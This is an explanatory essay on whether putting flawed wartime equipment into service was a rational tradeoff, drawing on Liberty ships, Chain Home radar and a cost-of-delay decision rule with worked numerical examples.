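# Whether accepting unreliable equipment was a rational wartime tradeoff

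## What does it mean to accept unreliable equipment in wartime?

Accepting unreliable equipment in wartime means putting a ship, aircraft or weapon into service before its makers have fixed its faults, in the belief that waiting would do more harm. Governments made that judgement many times during the Second World War, and in early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping put it in writing. It told its inspectors, with copies to the shipyards, that finishing serviceable ships early was "of greater national importance than the high measure of perfection required for full durability".

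The Truman Committee's *Merchant Shipping* (1944), a draft report from the Senate committee that investigated war production under Harry Truman, describes the Bureau as a private organisation of shipowners, shipbuilders and operators. The Bureau approved designs, inspected the yards' materials and work, and gave each vessel the classification that its insurance contract required. The instruction to relax standards therefore came from the people who normally insisted on durability. It mainly affected the Liberty ship, the standard cargo vessel, of which sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 in four years. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, the economist Thompson (1997) reads the letter as an explicit direction to put speed above safety, and notes that officials of the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency buying the ships, discussed it without criticising it. The letter's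 wording is a little milder than Thompson's reading. The Bureau offered to give up long life but still required the ships to be serviceable, though durability and serviceability are hard to separate in a hull, as cracks in some of the ships later showed.

The Bureau wrote when submarines, surface raiders and bombers were sinking ships faster than American yards could replace them. The United States had entered the war in December 1941 with 1,375 ocean-going merchant ships, able to carry nearly 12 million tons. By July 1942, according to the Truman Committee, it had slightly under 1,300. In March, the Maritime Commission's vice-chairman had said he could not see where the necessary ships would come from without new life in the yards, as the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Not Satisfactory Yet* (1942) reported.

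Reviving American shipbuilding required new yards and new workers. In 1936 only ten American yards could build an ocean-going ship 400 feet long; by June 1943, 81 could. The government pamphlet *Ships for Freedom* put employment in shipbuilding and repair at 132,000 in December 1939 and nearly 300,000 in June 1941, with 530,000 needed by September 1942. Very few of these workers knew both welding and shipbuilding.

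Britain's emergency had come earlier. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of the British official history of war production, records that the army left the equipment of eight to ten divisions behind in France. In June 1940 it had barely enough at home for two, and a German invasion seemed close. From then on, Britain had to rearm both for a battle that might come within weeks and for an offensive it could not launch for years.

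### Four kinds of unreliability

Plenty of wartime equipment disappointed its users even though no one had made a choice like the Bureau's, and the word "unreliable" covers at least four different situations.

Accepting a modest design that works is different from accepting unreliable equipment. For the Liberty ship, the Maritime Commission adapted a British tramp steamer whose basic plan was at least 25 years old. The Commission gave up speed by using a reciprocating steam engine, which drove the ship at only 11 knots, but operators had run such engines successfully for years, and the yards could get them without taking turbines and diesels that the Navy needed for warships.

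The Bureau's letter describes accepting a known fault to save time. Chain Home, the line of radar stations that Britain built along its coast before the war, could not see aircraft below about 1,000 feet, and its early displays required operators to do complex calculations. Lynch (2019) recounts in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* that the government kept building despite both defects and accepted that it would have to keep changing the design.

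Testing would have revealed other faults that nobody knew about, such as the tendency of American torpedoes to run deeper than their settings. These faults are less distinct from known ones than they seem. Steel mills supplied the Liberty yards with a steel they had developed for riveted ships, and the Truman Committee explained that there had been no time for the metallurgical research that would have shown which steel suited welding. Nobody weighed the weakness of the plate against the value of getting a ship sooner, because nobody had measured that weakness. But going ahead without the research was a decision, and we can ask whether it was a good one.

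Fraud and carelessness are separate cases. In April 1943 the FBI arrested seven former welders from the Bethlehem shipyards who, according to the press report *Defective Welding* (1943), admitted making bad welds so as to finish sooner and earn more. Thompson describes the trick, known as slugging, in which the welder laid unfused electrodes or bits of iron in the groove between two plates and ran a thin weld over the top. These men traded quality for speed, but they did it for their own pay and hid it from the government, which could not weigh a weakness it did not know about. The same is true of steel plate from the Carnegie-Illinois company. *U.S. Steel Tests* reported in March 1943 that company employees had told the Truman Committee about false strengths entered in the plate's test records.

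Fraud is partly relevant here, for two reasons. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, so the official push for speed helped to create the motive. Rooting out bad work also takes time. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported that the Truman Committee had found falsified tests and forged inspection reports at the Wright company's aircraft engine plant in Lockland, Ohio. The Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) shows that when the Army tightened inspection, the plant's output fell from 1,481 engines in April 1943 to 829 in May, against a May schedule of 1,700. The Navy's aviation bureau agreed that the irregularities needed correcting but thought the loss of engines was out of proportion to them. Later checks found that engines built in the three months before the clean-up had averaged 669 hours in the air, and the Army's air arm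 judged them satisfactory. That judgment deserves some discount, since investigators had blamed the same service for poor supervision of the plant. Still, the Navy's complaint was reasonable, and it repeated the Bureau's argument, applied to faults that no official had chosen.

### What else could they have done?

Whether it makes sense to accept a flawed design depends on the alternatives. There are usually four, and British decisions between 1935 and 1940 include an example of each.

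The simplest alternative is to wait. In August 1940 the Chiefs of Staff concluded that neither the army nor the air programme could come to fruition before 1942, and that trying to force a decision in 1941 would put later strength at risk, so they chose to hold back. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor* makes clear that this choice applied only to the offensive; nobody proposed to wait for fighters that summer.

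For both fighters and bombers, the government chose to build existing designs. In May 1940 the new Ministry of Aircraft Production put all its effort into five types already in quantity production, including the Hurricane and Spitfire, and suspended work on others. Deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September. To achieve this, the Ministry knowingly used up stocks of materials and components that later production would need. Within two months it was bringing the suspended types back into its programme.

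A military can fall back on an older design only if one exists and works, and an old method may be as untested as a new one. Before radar, Britain detected distant aircraft by listening for them. According to Glueckstein (2022), Robert Watson-Watt, the physicist who led the radar work, warned Winston Churchill in 1936 that the services had tried this acoustic system only in artificially simple conditions.

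A third option is to test equipment while producing it, which people in military procurement now call concurrency. The British government approved a coastal radar system in September 1935, the same month Watson-Watt's team tested the pulse method it would use, and funded the first five stations in December. These stations could not detect low-flying aircraft, so the government added a second set, Chain Home Low, with shorter towers that could detect an aircraft at 500 feet. The first of these opened on 1 November 1939, two months into the war. Concurrency works well for faults that engineers can fix by adding something, but much less well for faults in every unit already built.

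Finally, a military can field a few unreliable sets and hold back the rest. In July 1939 Sholto Douglas, a senior officer at the Air Ministry, ordered 21 handmade airborne radar sets. Six were for Fighter Command, and Douglas kept the others for emergencies. By 30 August four Blenheim aircraft carried the equipment, according to *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, a study by Campbell, Douglas's daughter and biographer. The purpose was to work out how to use radar in the air. Four aircraft were enough for that but far too few to defend a country at night, so the method is weak when the need is already pressing.

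### When is the choice rational?

Accepting faulty equipment is rational if the people deciding have good reason to expect it to do less harm than their other options, given what they know and what they could find out in the time available. Officials who could have run a cheap, quick test but didn't cannot use their ignorance of its result as an excuse. But they can't be faulted for failing to choose an option that did not exist, such as a fully developed radar in 1939.

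Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, reasoned this way in March 1940 when he wrote that radar was "very capricious and unreliable, but it is better than nothing", since it was the best evidence he had of what was happening over the sea. He was comparing radar with the available alternative. The Battle of Britain was still four months off, so he could not know how the stations would perform in it. His judgement would have been no worse if German bombers had come in under the radar and destroyed his airfields. Equally, an enemy's blunder does not make a reckless decision sound, though people tend to forget this when they judge wartime decisions by their results.

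A rational choice may also be unfair. The Bureau wrote to inspectors and shipyards, but other people sailed in the ships. By mid-1944, only one structural failure had both sunk a Liberty ship and cost lives, and it killed eleven people. A government can have excellent reasons for taking a risk and still owe the people exposed to it at least an effort to keep them out of the worst danger. The War Department made such an effort in 1943, when it was short of troopships and put soldiers into converted Liberty ships. It recognised some danger in this and planned to use the ships in convoy and in waters where enemy action was slight. The Truman Committee credited the policy with getting more than 800,000 troops overseas who would not otherwise have reached the front, and knew of no deaths from it. Whether the soldiers had any say is a separate question, and a favourable balance of expected losses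 does not show that the risk was fair to those who bore it.

### The third best

Watson-Watt argued for delivering radar quickly rather than perfecting it. His rule, which Glueckstein quotes from Watson-Watt's 1959 memoir, was to give users "the third best to go on with", because the second best arrives too late and the best never arrives. He called this outlook the "Cult of the Imperfect". The argument is a serious one, because equipment that arrives after a battle can't affect it, and a designer who waits until no further improvement is possible will never finish.

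Chain Home is the best evidence for accepting unreliable equipment. It went from an idea in early 1935 to 20 working stations by September 1939. Lynch thinks it unlikely that a team seeking perfection from the start would have had it ready for the Battle of Britain. That seems right, although he grants that the Luftwaffe might have failed even against a Britain without radar. In his account, the developers were more careful than the slogan suggests. They put a flawed system into use as long as it improved on what they had and they had a reasonable chance of fixing its flaws later.

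The rule takes for granted the two conditions a decision-maker most needs to establish, that the third best is worth having and that the second best will come too late. Neither held very well for night fighting in 1940. While Fighter Command waited for the Beaufighter, a heavier aircraft with room for radar and an operator, it sent up Hurricanes and Defiants whose crews had to find bombers in the dark by eye. Between 10 July and 11 August, 28 of the Command's 115 accidents happened in night flying practice, and six of those were fatal. Campbell judges that successful interceptions in no way made up for these accidents. Crews would have needed some night practice whatever they flew, and Douglas, who had championed the stopgap, later defended it by pointing to the bombers its pilots sighted in early 1941. But the second best did arrive, with a Beaufighter squadron operational by mid-September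 and making its first successful interception in mid-October. In 1941 airborne radar, working with new ground stations that guided the fighters, helped to end the night raids.

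## How can the cost of defects be weighed against the cost of delay?

An official deciding whether to take Watson-Watt's third best can put the harm done by its faults and the harm done by waiting into a single comparison. Suppose engineers would need d months to remove a fault. Taking the equipment now gives the armed forces the use of it for those d months, at the price of whatever extra harm the fault does. Accepting the fault is the better choice if

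B(d) > (p1 − p2) · L · n + R − I

B(d), the cost of delay, is the benefit of having the equipment during the delay. p1 is the share of rushed units that will fail, and p2 is the share of later units that will fail, since waiting rarely produces perfect equipment. L is the loss from each failure, and n is the number of units at risk. (p1 − p2) · L · n is therefore the excess failure cost, the losses from the rushed version beyond those the better version would have suffered. R is the cost of retrofitting, which means repairing or modifying units already built. I is the value of what people learn by using the equipment early, and it has a minus sign because it favours accepting the equipment.

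If the retrofit fixes only part of the fault, p1 has to be the failure rate after the retrofit, or the calculation counts the same harm twice. L has to include a lost unit's price, its crew and the service it would have given later. Any figure for L therefore involves a judgement about the value of lives, even if that judgement is unstated.

### An invented example

A navy might have to choose between 100 escort vessels now, with steering gear that sometimes jams, and 100 sound ones in eight months. The escorts would save merchant ships and cargo worth $10 million a month. The navy expects to lose 10% of the rushed vessels to mechanical failure, compared with 2% of the later ones, at $5 million each. Strengthening the rushed vessels' gear in port would cost $150,000 a vessel, or $15 million in all. The builders would learn things worth $5 million from the vessels' early service.

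The excess failures cost $40 million, or eight vessels at $5 million each. Adding the cost of the retrofit and subtracting the value of the learning brings the cost of accepting the flawed vessels to $50 million. Waiting costs $80 million, so the navy should accept them.

The break-even delay is the length of delay whose cost equals the excess failure cost. Here it is four months if only failures are counted, and five if the retrofit and the learning are included. The navy therefore only needs to know whether the repair would take more than five months, not exactly how long it would take.

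Fairly ordinary revisions reverse the answer (figures in millions of dollars):

| Change to the example | Cost of delay | Cost of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | Accept |
| The repair takes four months | 40 | 50 | Wait |
| The escorts save $6 million a month | 48 | 50 | Wait |
| 18% of the rushed vessels fail | 80 | 90 | Wait |
| Each loss costs $9 million | 80 | 82 | Wait |
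| 10% of the later vessels fail too | 80 | 10 | Accept |

When no one can repair a fault in service, R falls to zero but p1 rises, so the fault is worse than the saving in R suggests. If 20% of the vessels would fail without the retrofit, accepting them costs $85 million and the navy should wait.

The number of vessels has a different effect, because a smaller fleet reduces both the savings from accepting flawed vessels and the cost of their defects. When the repair needs only four months, the full fleet of 100 fails the test. Sending out just 20 of the flawed vessels would save $8 million over those four months. Their excess failures would also cost $8 million and their retrofits $3 million, but the navy would still gain $5 million from experience, so accepting them would cost $6 million, less than it saves. This result assumes that the navy learns as much from 20 vessels as from 100. Sholto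 Douglas was relying on something similar when he put airborne radar into a few aircraft and held back other sets.

### Estimating the delay and its price

The cost of delay is the benefit forfeited while a weapon is unfinished. If the benefit is constant, this is the monthly benefit multiplied by the number of months. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives a more general form. If v(t) is the benefit at time t, then the cost of a d-month delay, B(d), is the area under v(t) between now and month d. In a war, the benefit is very uneven over time. A two-month delay might forfeit almost no benefit in a quiet winter but a great deal just before an invasion. Scherer and Merton Peck, his co-author on a 1962 book about weapons acquisition, accounted for this by weighting combat needs by their probability. That is reasonable for long-range planning, but it averages away the date that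 a wartime official may care about most.

Protection also has no market price, and the encyclopedia article *Economics of Defense* points out that there is no generally accepted value for an increment of defence. Officials have to guess what the enemy will do, and they often guess badly. Marshall and Meckling (1962), of the RAND Corporation, a research institute advising the US Air Force, recalled in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* that American planners had sometimes overestimated the enemy's weapons. An official who does this will usually set B(d) too high and so overvalue haste.

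The length of a delay is hard to forecast. Marshall and Meckling compared early estimates with results for ten American weapon systems and found that, on average, the systems took 1.5 times as long as planned and became operational two years late. The worst took 2.5 times as long. If the navy's four-month repair slipped by the average factor, it would take six months and cost $60 million in lost protection, and waiting would turn out to be the wrong decision.

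The same optimism affects estimates of the rushed version, so this is not only an argument for haste. Marshall and Meckling found that reliability was worse than expected more often than not. Across 22 systems, the latest estimates of production cost averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 times the earliest, even after adjustments for inflation and changes in output. These systems were whole new weapons. Forecasts were better for modest projects and in the later stages of development, so a factor of 1.5 is probably too pessimistic for repairing a known fault in a finished design.

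Economists disagreed about how much of this error better management could remove. Burton Klein, another RAND economist, thought that development was mainly a process of learning and that its surprises were largely unavoidable. Replying to Klein (1962) in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Scherer said that under 30% of the overruns his group had studied came from technical difficulties that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable. He blamed the rest on causes such as salesmanship, changes of plan, slow decisions and lack of funds. Klein wanted far more evidence before he would accept this, and Scherer called the figure a guess. But if Scherer was even roughly right, some governments that accepted a fault to save time could have saved that time by running the programme better.

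Klein and Scherer agreed more closely about reliability. Klein considered it one of the most unpredictable things about new equipment, and Scherer thought that uncertainty about it usually lasted until late in development. Officials must therefore decide whether to rush while p1, the number they most need, is usually still uncertain. Klein explains that the uncertainty lasts because engineers run a machine until it breaks, modify it, run it again, and move on to harsher conditions once it copes with easy ones. Experts often cannot agree on what caused a breakdown. In all but two of the dozen postwar airborne radar programmes Klein examined, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, even though almost all the programmes were based on principles well known by 1945.

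Klein saw much to gain from rushing aircraft and missiles into test, but called this "an entirely different matter from rushing them into production". For urgent cases, Scherer advised limiting ambition from the start and specifying components that already worked, because an ambitious weapon that goes into production halfway through development probably won't work very well. The Liberty ship's old-fashioned steam engine fits that advice, but its welded hull doesn't, because it was made of steel that the mills had developed for riveting.

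### Paying for time

So far the delay has been treated as fixed, but managers can shorten it by spending more. Peck and Scherer described a curve on which a project finishes sooner only at a higher cost. Managers can assign more engineers, start one test before learning everything from the last, or pursue several designs at once. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) found that expected cost generally rises at an increasing rate as managers cut the expected time. They should stop spending to shorten the project when saving one more month would cost as much as the month is worth.

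In the invented example, a month is worth $10 million. If the navy could spend $15 million to cut the repair from eight months to three, waiting would cost $45 million in total, less than the $50 million cost of accepting the flawed vessels. An official who compares the flawed vessels only with the original eight-month repair will miss this option. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, denied that there was any tradeoff and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks he had overheads in mind, which accumulate for as long as a project lasts. Speeding up a slow project can therefore reduce its total cost, but beyond some speed, going faster no longer does.

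Richard Nelson, also at RAND, showed in 1961 that pursuing several designs at once can save money as well as time. Scherer describes Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while any other needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the air force should expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two, it should expect to spend $88 million and wait 50.8 months, because the chance of finding at least one good design rises from 40% to 64%.

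Nelson then supposed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice. At $10 million a month, six would be best. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, building prototypes one after another and abandoning the poor ones. With up to three attempts, this lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but lengthens the expected time to 65.7 months, so it suits a country at peace better than one that is losing ships.

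A second design is also insurance. If the first one's faults prove worse than expected, the force can use the second instead, which reduces L. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel development most strongly where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The insurance is weaker if the designs share a weakness. Scherer makes this point about organisations that run several projects but favour the same technical approach in all of them, and it applies equally to two ships built from the same unsuitable steel. Engineers may well be scarcer than money in wartime, and, as Scherer warned Klein, parallel work spreads the best of them thinly and can leave managers with more alternatives than they can evaluate.

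### Waiting to learn, and learning by using

The decision rule compares accepting equipment now with waiting for a fixed period, but it leaves out the possibility that something learned in the meantime would change the decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this for land that developers could not restore once they had built on it. Keeping the land wild for now has an extra value, called the option value of waiting, because its owners may learn more about what it is worth and can still build later. The OECD names three conditions for this value: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn.

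The option to wait can be worth a lot, because an investor who waits can still profit if a project's value rises and can walk away if it falls. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) models a project whose benefits and costs drift unpredictably over time. Under reasonable assumptions, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In one case, the working version (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) valued the right to invest at 25 cents per dollar of cost, even though investing at once would have gained nothing. The navy's benefit of $80 million is only 1.6 times its $50 million cost, so by the doubling standard it should wait.

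But the doubling standard does not carry over directly to a war. In this model, waiting has no value if the investor is certain to recover the cost, and a vessel that a yard can repair is partly recoverable. McDonald and Siegel also found that the case for waiting weakens when a project's value is more likely to drop suddenly to zero, as an escort programme's might if the enemy won the battle at sea first. Most importantly, their investor loses only income by waiting, while a navy loses merchant crews, which is as irreversible as losing escort crews. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay the escorts only to the extent that accepting them with defects would be harder to undo than the delay.

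Delay is also justified only if people learn something from it, and much of what matters about equipment can be learned only in service. Rosenberg (1982), in *Inside the Black Box*, notes that metal fatigue in aircraft becomes apparent only after extensive use. He also cites Bell Laboratories' electronic telephone exchanges, where engineers could fix programming faults only by letting the system handle real calls. He called the gains from such experience "learning by using". Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, report from his work that maintaining a jet engine after a decade of use may cost only 30% of what it cost at first.

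Von Hippel and Tyre studied this process in two new machines for assembling circuit boards. Users found 27 problems serious enough to need repair, and 22 of them had surprised both the users and the developers. One machine's camera failed on light yellow boards because the factory had happened to send the developers green samples. The developers missed another fault in the laboratory because they had held components down with adhesive tape instead of solder paste to avoid the rules on hazardous materials.

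These cases support giving I a positive value, but they also show how much a better test might have caught. For 15 of the 22 surprises, the relevant information already existed in the factory when the developers designed the machine, and in ten of those cases the developers had it. Von Hippel and Tyre reasonably reply that a machine and a factory have too many features for anyone to check every combination. Even so, a realistic trial using ordinary boards and real solder would probably have exposed several of the faults. It is also easier to learn from failures in a factory, where operators can see the machine stop and call the engineers, than from the loss of a ship and its crew, which may leave no evidence of what went wrong.

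Option value therefore favours waiting, while learning by using favours early service. A small first batch can start the learning while leaving the larger commitment open. Rosenberg quotes the economist William Hughes on power stations, where the important problems might not appear for several years, however many copies were built. Hughes thought the best number of pioneering units in the first two or three years was usually between two and half a dozen. This supports the assumption behind the navy's batch of 20, at least for faults that take time to appear. A larger fleet will, however, reveal rare faults sooner.

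### Where the rule breaks down

The excess failure cost is an average, so it can understate the harm from correlated failures, in which one shared fault disables many units at once. Suppose the navy's eight extra losses are instead an extra 8% chance that all 100 vessels fail in the same month. The expected number of losses is still eight, so the formula still gives $40 million. But a navy can replace eight escorts, while losing all 100 might halt its convoys. If that disaster would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $160 million and the navy should wait. A better estimate multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, instead of multiplying one average loss by the number of units.

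The second difficulty is that the loss may be unlimited. Averaging makes sense for a government that will face many such choices, because several good results can make up for a bad one. It makes much less sense if one bad result could lose the war. L then can't be credibly estimated, and the answer depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. In a desperate war, though, delay may also lead to defeat. It is then sensible to compare the chance of defeat under each course, rather than the monetary costs. A government might rightly accept equipment that added one percentage point to the risk of defeat if waiting would add three.

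Often no one knows the failure rate, but an official can still use the rule to calculate the highest rate worth accepting. With every other figure unchanged, the navy should accept the escorts as long as fewer than 16% of the rushed vessels fail. It can then look for evidence that the rate is lower than that. If each vessel had a 16% chance of failing a trial, the chance that 18 in a row would pass is about 4%, so a clean run of 18 would be quite strong evidence. But this works only if the trial resembles service and lasts long enough for the fault to appear, so a week in calm water would reveal little about how a vessel would hold up over a year in the North Atlantic.

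Finally, the rule treats the enemy's timetable as fixed. A rival who sees new escorts arriving may rush its own new submarine into service despite its faults. If that response cancelled half the benefit, B(d) would fall from $80 million to $40 million, and accepting the unreliable escorts would no longer be worthwhile. Both sides would then have worse equipment and little advantage. The effect is probably small between enemies already producing as fast as they can, and larger between rivals who can still speed up.

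### Five questions for any case

Historians seldom have figures for every term in the rule, and wartime officials had fewer. Answering five questions provides most of the information needed to apply it. The first can settle a case on its own, while the other four have to be weighed together.

1. Did the fault buy time? If the equipment could have arrived on the same date without the fault, d is zero and so is the benefit of accepting it. It isn't enough to show that the country was in a hurry. Someone has to be able to name the test, material or redesign that would have held up delivery.
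2. Was the loss bounded? This depends on how many units the fault could disable at once, and on whether the force could carry on without them.
3. Could people repair the equipment in use? They had to notice the fault, trace its cause and reach the part that needed changing, and commanders had to be able to spare the units while the work went on.
4. Was there a fallback? An older or rival design limits the damage if it works, is available in useful numbers and doesn't share the fault.
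5. Was the need urgent? What counts is whether the equipment would have made a difference in the particular months that haste gained. A weapon that sits in a depot until the better version is ready has bought nothing, however serious the war.

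## Would waiting for better ships have moved more cargo?

In the autumn of 1940, American officials could choose between a slow cargo ship that new yards could build quickly and a faster ship that would take longer to build. They recorded each ship's expected delivery date and cost, so we can estimate the loss from delay using what they knew at the time.

German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them, so in September 1940 Britain sent a mission to North America to order at least 60 slow, simple steamers of British design. Each was to carry about 10,000 deadweight tons, a measure of the weight a ship can load. Rear Admiral Emory Land, the chairman of the Maritime Commission, was content for the British to buy such ships but did not want them for the United States. According to Bourneuf's *Workhorse of the Fleet* (2008), Land wrote on 18 November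 that the type was "for emergency use only" and that the Commission should build its own standard designs, made to last 20 years. He warned that anyone who hoped for quick deliveries from a bigger expansion would be greatly disappointed. Land was cautious because the United States had mass-produced cargo ships during the First World War and had far too many afterwards.

Land gave in gradually. On 2 December 1940 he told President Roosevelt that he liked the idea of building two emergency ships for every standard one, and on 26 December he backed a plan for 200 emergency ships, though he also wanted 100 fast ones. Roosevelt authorised the new yards on 28 December and announced the programme on 3 January 1941.

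### Land's two ships

On 29 November, while he was still opposed, Land had sent the White House a comparison of two types of ship, each of which would carry 9,500 tons. Type A was the simple British design, and Type B was the Commission's standard freighter, the C-1 or C-2. The first five rows below are his estimates, and the rest are derived from them. A way is the berth on which a yard assembles a hull, and a ship-month is one ship available for service for one month.

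| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 knots | 15–16 knots |
| Cost per ship | $1.4–1.6 million | $2.25–2.5 million |
| First delivery | 11 months | 15 months |
| Deliveries after that | 100 a year on 27 ways | 50 a year on 25 ways |
| Useful life | 5 years | 20 years |
| Ships delivered by month 24 | about 108 | about 38 |
| Ship-months by month 24 | about 700 | about 170 |
| The same, adjusted for speed | about 700 | about 260 |

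By month 24, the yards would have delivered about 108 Type A ships, at 8.3 a month for 13 months. Because the ships arrive at an even rate, the average one would have served for six and a half months, for a total of about 700 ship-months. The yards would have delivered Type B ships for only nine months, at 4.2 a month, and the average one would have served for four and a half months. About 33 Type A ships would already have been at sea when the first Type B left its yard.

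The last row is generous to Type B because it assumes that a ship at 15.5 knots always did 55% more work than one at 10. Ships spend much of their time loading and unloading, and if a slow ship spends half its time in port, the faster one completes only about 22% more voyages. A convoy also moves at the speed of its slowest ship. Land played down the value of speed in convoy when he wrote to Roosevelt on 6 December, arguing that aircraft and warships gave better protection.

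Even on the generous assumption, Type A would have done about 2.7 times as much work as Type B in the first two years. Waiting for Type B would have moved more cargo only if faults had cut Type A's service by more than three-fifths. Land preferred Type B, so he had little reason to overstate the case for Type A.

The two types, however, cost nearly the same for the capacity they provided. Using the middle of each range, Type A cost about $15.80 for every ton of cargo it could move at one knot, and Type B about $16.10. But if Type A lasts five years and Type B lasts 20, a year of that capacity costs about $3.20 from Type A and 80 cents from Type B.

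Type B therefore looks better over longer periods, although it takes a surprisingly long time to catch up. If both programmes had continued at Land's rates, Type A would have added about 29% more carrying capacity each year, even with Type B's speed counted in full. Type B could have gained ground only once the first Type A ships wore out. If Type A ships lasted five years, their fleet would have stopped growing at 500 ships. The Type B fleet would have matched that fleet's capacity nearly eight years after the order, and its total cargo carried after about eleven years.

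Land and Roosevelt could have disagreed about what to build even if they had agreed on every figure. Land was responsible for a merchant fleet that had to make money in peacetime, and the United States was still at peace in November 1940. He advised shifting to Type A "only if compelled to do so". Roosevelt expected a world shipping shortage sooner or later and wanted tonnage ready for it. Once the shortage became the main concern, Land's own estimates supported building Type A, which he had opposed.

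### An old engine in a new kind of hull

Land's comparison leaves out one drawback of Type B. He thought Type A would probably not interfere with the Navy's programme, but Type B would compete with it for machinery and force a change in priorities. A steam turbine turns much faster than a propeller should, so it needs large, precisely cut reduction gears, and American factories could not make enough turbines or gears for both warships and freighters. Since Land believed that warships protected merchant ships better than speed did, this competition was a serious objection to the type he preferred.

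The choice of engine soon drew public criticism. In July 1941, the newspaper correspondent Richard Stokes wrote that the Commission had acted hastily and produced ideal targets for dive-bombers and submarines. He reported that some critics wanted to scrap the whole programme, while more moderate ones wanted enough extra power to give a ship a chance of escape if the first torpedo missed. Rear Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, asked Flesher, a member of his staff, for an assessment. Flesher replied that turbine and gear production through 1943 would not meet even the needs of the Navy and the standard freighters, so the old reciprocating engine, in which steam drives pistons, was the only possible solution.

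That claim is probably true of a programme on this scale, but it is a little too absolute. In April 1941 Congress authorised another 306 merchant ships: 112 emergency ships, 122 standard freighters and 72 tankers. According to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, the builders of the tankers avoided the shortage of gears by using turbines to generate electricity for motors, which gave about 15 knots. The list also shows that the United States built slow and faster ships side by side, so the practical question was how to divide the yards between them.

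The reciprocating engine had advantages besides availability. The Liberty's triple-expansion version, which used the same steam in three cylinders in turn, dated from about 1880, and retired engineers who returned to sea already knew how to run it. An Ohio company that had built very few marine engines since 1922 signed a contract for the British order in January 1941, delivered the first engine in July and finished all 60 by New Year's Day 1942. This required draughtsmen to turn about 80 British drawings, which left many details to workshop practice, into some 550. Bourneuf quotes a maintenance official who had seen crews take pistons from an engine built on the West Coast and fit them, without machining, into one built on the East Coast. A ship in a foreign port could therefore get spare parts from a wreck.

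The Commission also considered a new hull. In the first week of January 1941, its designers drew an alternative to the British ship. It had straighter lines, so yards would have fewer plates to heat and bend. Most people at a meeting on 8 January thought it would be easier to build. William Francis Gibbs, whose firm was already redrawing the British plans for American yards, pointed out that a new design would cause further delay. Others replied that faster deliveries later might more than make up for a slow start.

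This was Land's problem on a smaller scale, and the answer depended on the length of the production run. Vickery chose the British design because he judged that its curved frames would add only slightly to the labour and that a hull untested at sea was risky. His choice seems sound for the 200 ships then planned. Over the 2,710 that the yards eventually built, a simpler hull might well have made up for an initial delay, but nobody in January 1941 was planning on that scale.

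The design that was quick to build was therefore partly a proven one. The British hull came from the *Dorington Court*, whose builders had refined its shape by towing models in a tank, and the engine was older still. The new part was the American method of construction, which replaced most of the riveting with welding. The British mission agreed to this because it made labour easier to find and production faster. Its leaders soon noticed that welds shrank as they cooled and could make a hull sag by an inch or two. At the yard in Richmond, California, the sun's heat distorted hulls so much during the day that workers took the final sightings for the propeller shaft between midnight and two in the morning. The builders could measure these effects and work around them, but they knew much less about how a welded hull would behave in cold, heavy seas, where some later cracked.

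### Forecasts and deliveries

Land's forecasts for the first ships were good. The British signed their contracts on 20 December 1940, took delivery of their first ship ten months later and had all 60 by November 1942. The first Liberty ship entered service on 30 December 1941, a year after Roosevelt authorised the yards.

After that, output far exceeded the forecast. Land had predicted 108 ships and 700 ship-months of service. By the end of November 1942, two years after his comparison, the yards had delivered 462 Liberty ships, which had provided roughly 1,800 ship-months before deducting sinkings. Most of the difference came from the number of ways, which eventually reached 159 instead of 27. The yards also built more ships on each way than the 3.7 a year Land had expected. In 1943 they averaged at least 7.8, even though some yards spent part of the year building other vessels.

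The next table combines Bourneuf's monthly counts of Liberty ships with tonnages for all the Commission's vessels from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*.

| Quarter | Liberty ships delivered | Average building time in the quarter's last month (days) | All Commission vessels (million deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 1942 | 31 | 218 | 0.78 |
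| Apr–Jun 1942 | 120 | 122 | 1.77 |
| Jul–Sep 1942 | 176 | 70 | 2.56 |
| Oct–Dec 1942 | 215 | 55 | 2.98 |
| Jan–Mar 1943 | 263 | 60 | 3.76 |
| Apr–Jun 1943 | 345 | 56 | 5.06 |
| Jul–Sep 1943 | 325 | 42 | 5.03 |
| Oct–Dec 1943 | 305 | 42 | 5.44 |

The yards delivered 1.16 million tons in all of 1941, including just two Liberty ships, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1945). By December 1943 they were delivering over 2 million tons in a month.

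The early months mattered most because losses were worst then. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021) reports Allied losses of 6.4 million deadweight tons in the first half of 1942. American yards delivered about 2.55 million tons in that time, or two tons for every five lost. New construction nearly matched sinkings in July, clearly exceeded them in September, and fell behind again only in November.

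The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1943) gives a gloomier figure, a net Allied loss of 1 million tons over the year to June 1943. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own count of deliveries. American yards completed 14.4 million tons that year, so losses would have had to exceed 15 million, a faster rate than in the disastrous first half of 1942. The turning point in the autumn of 1942 is more believable.

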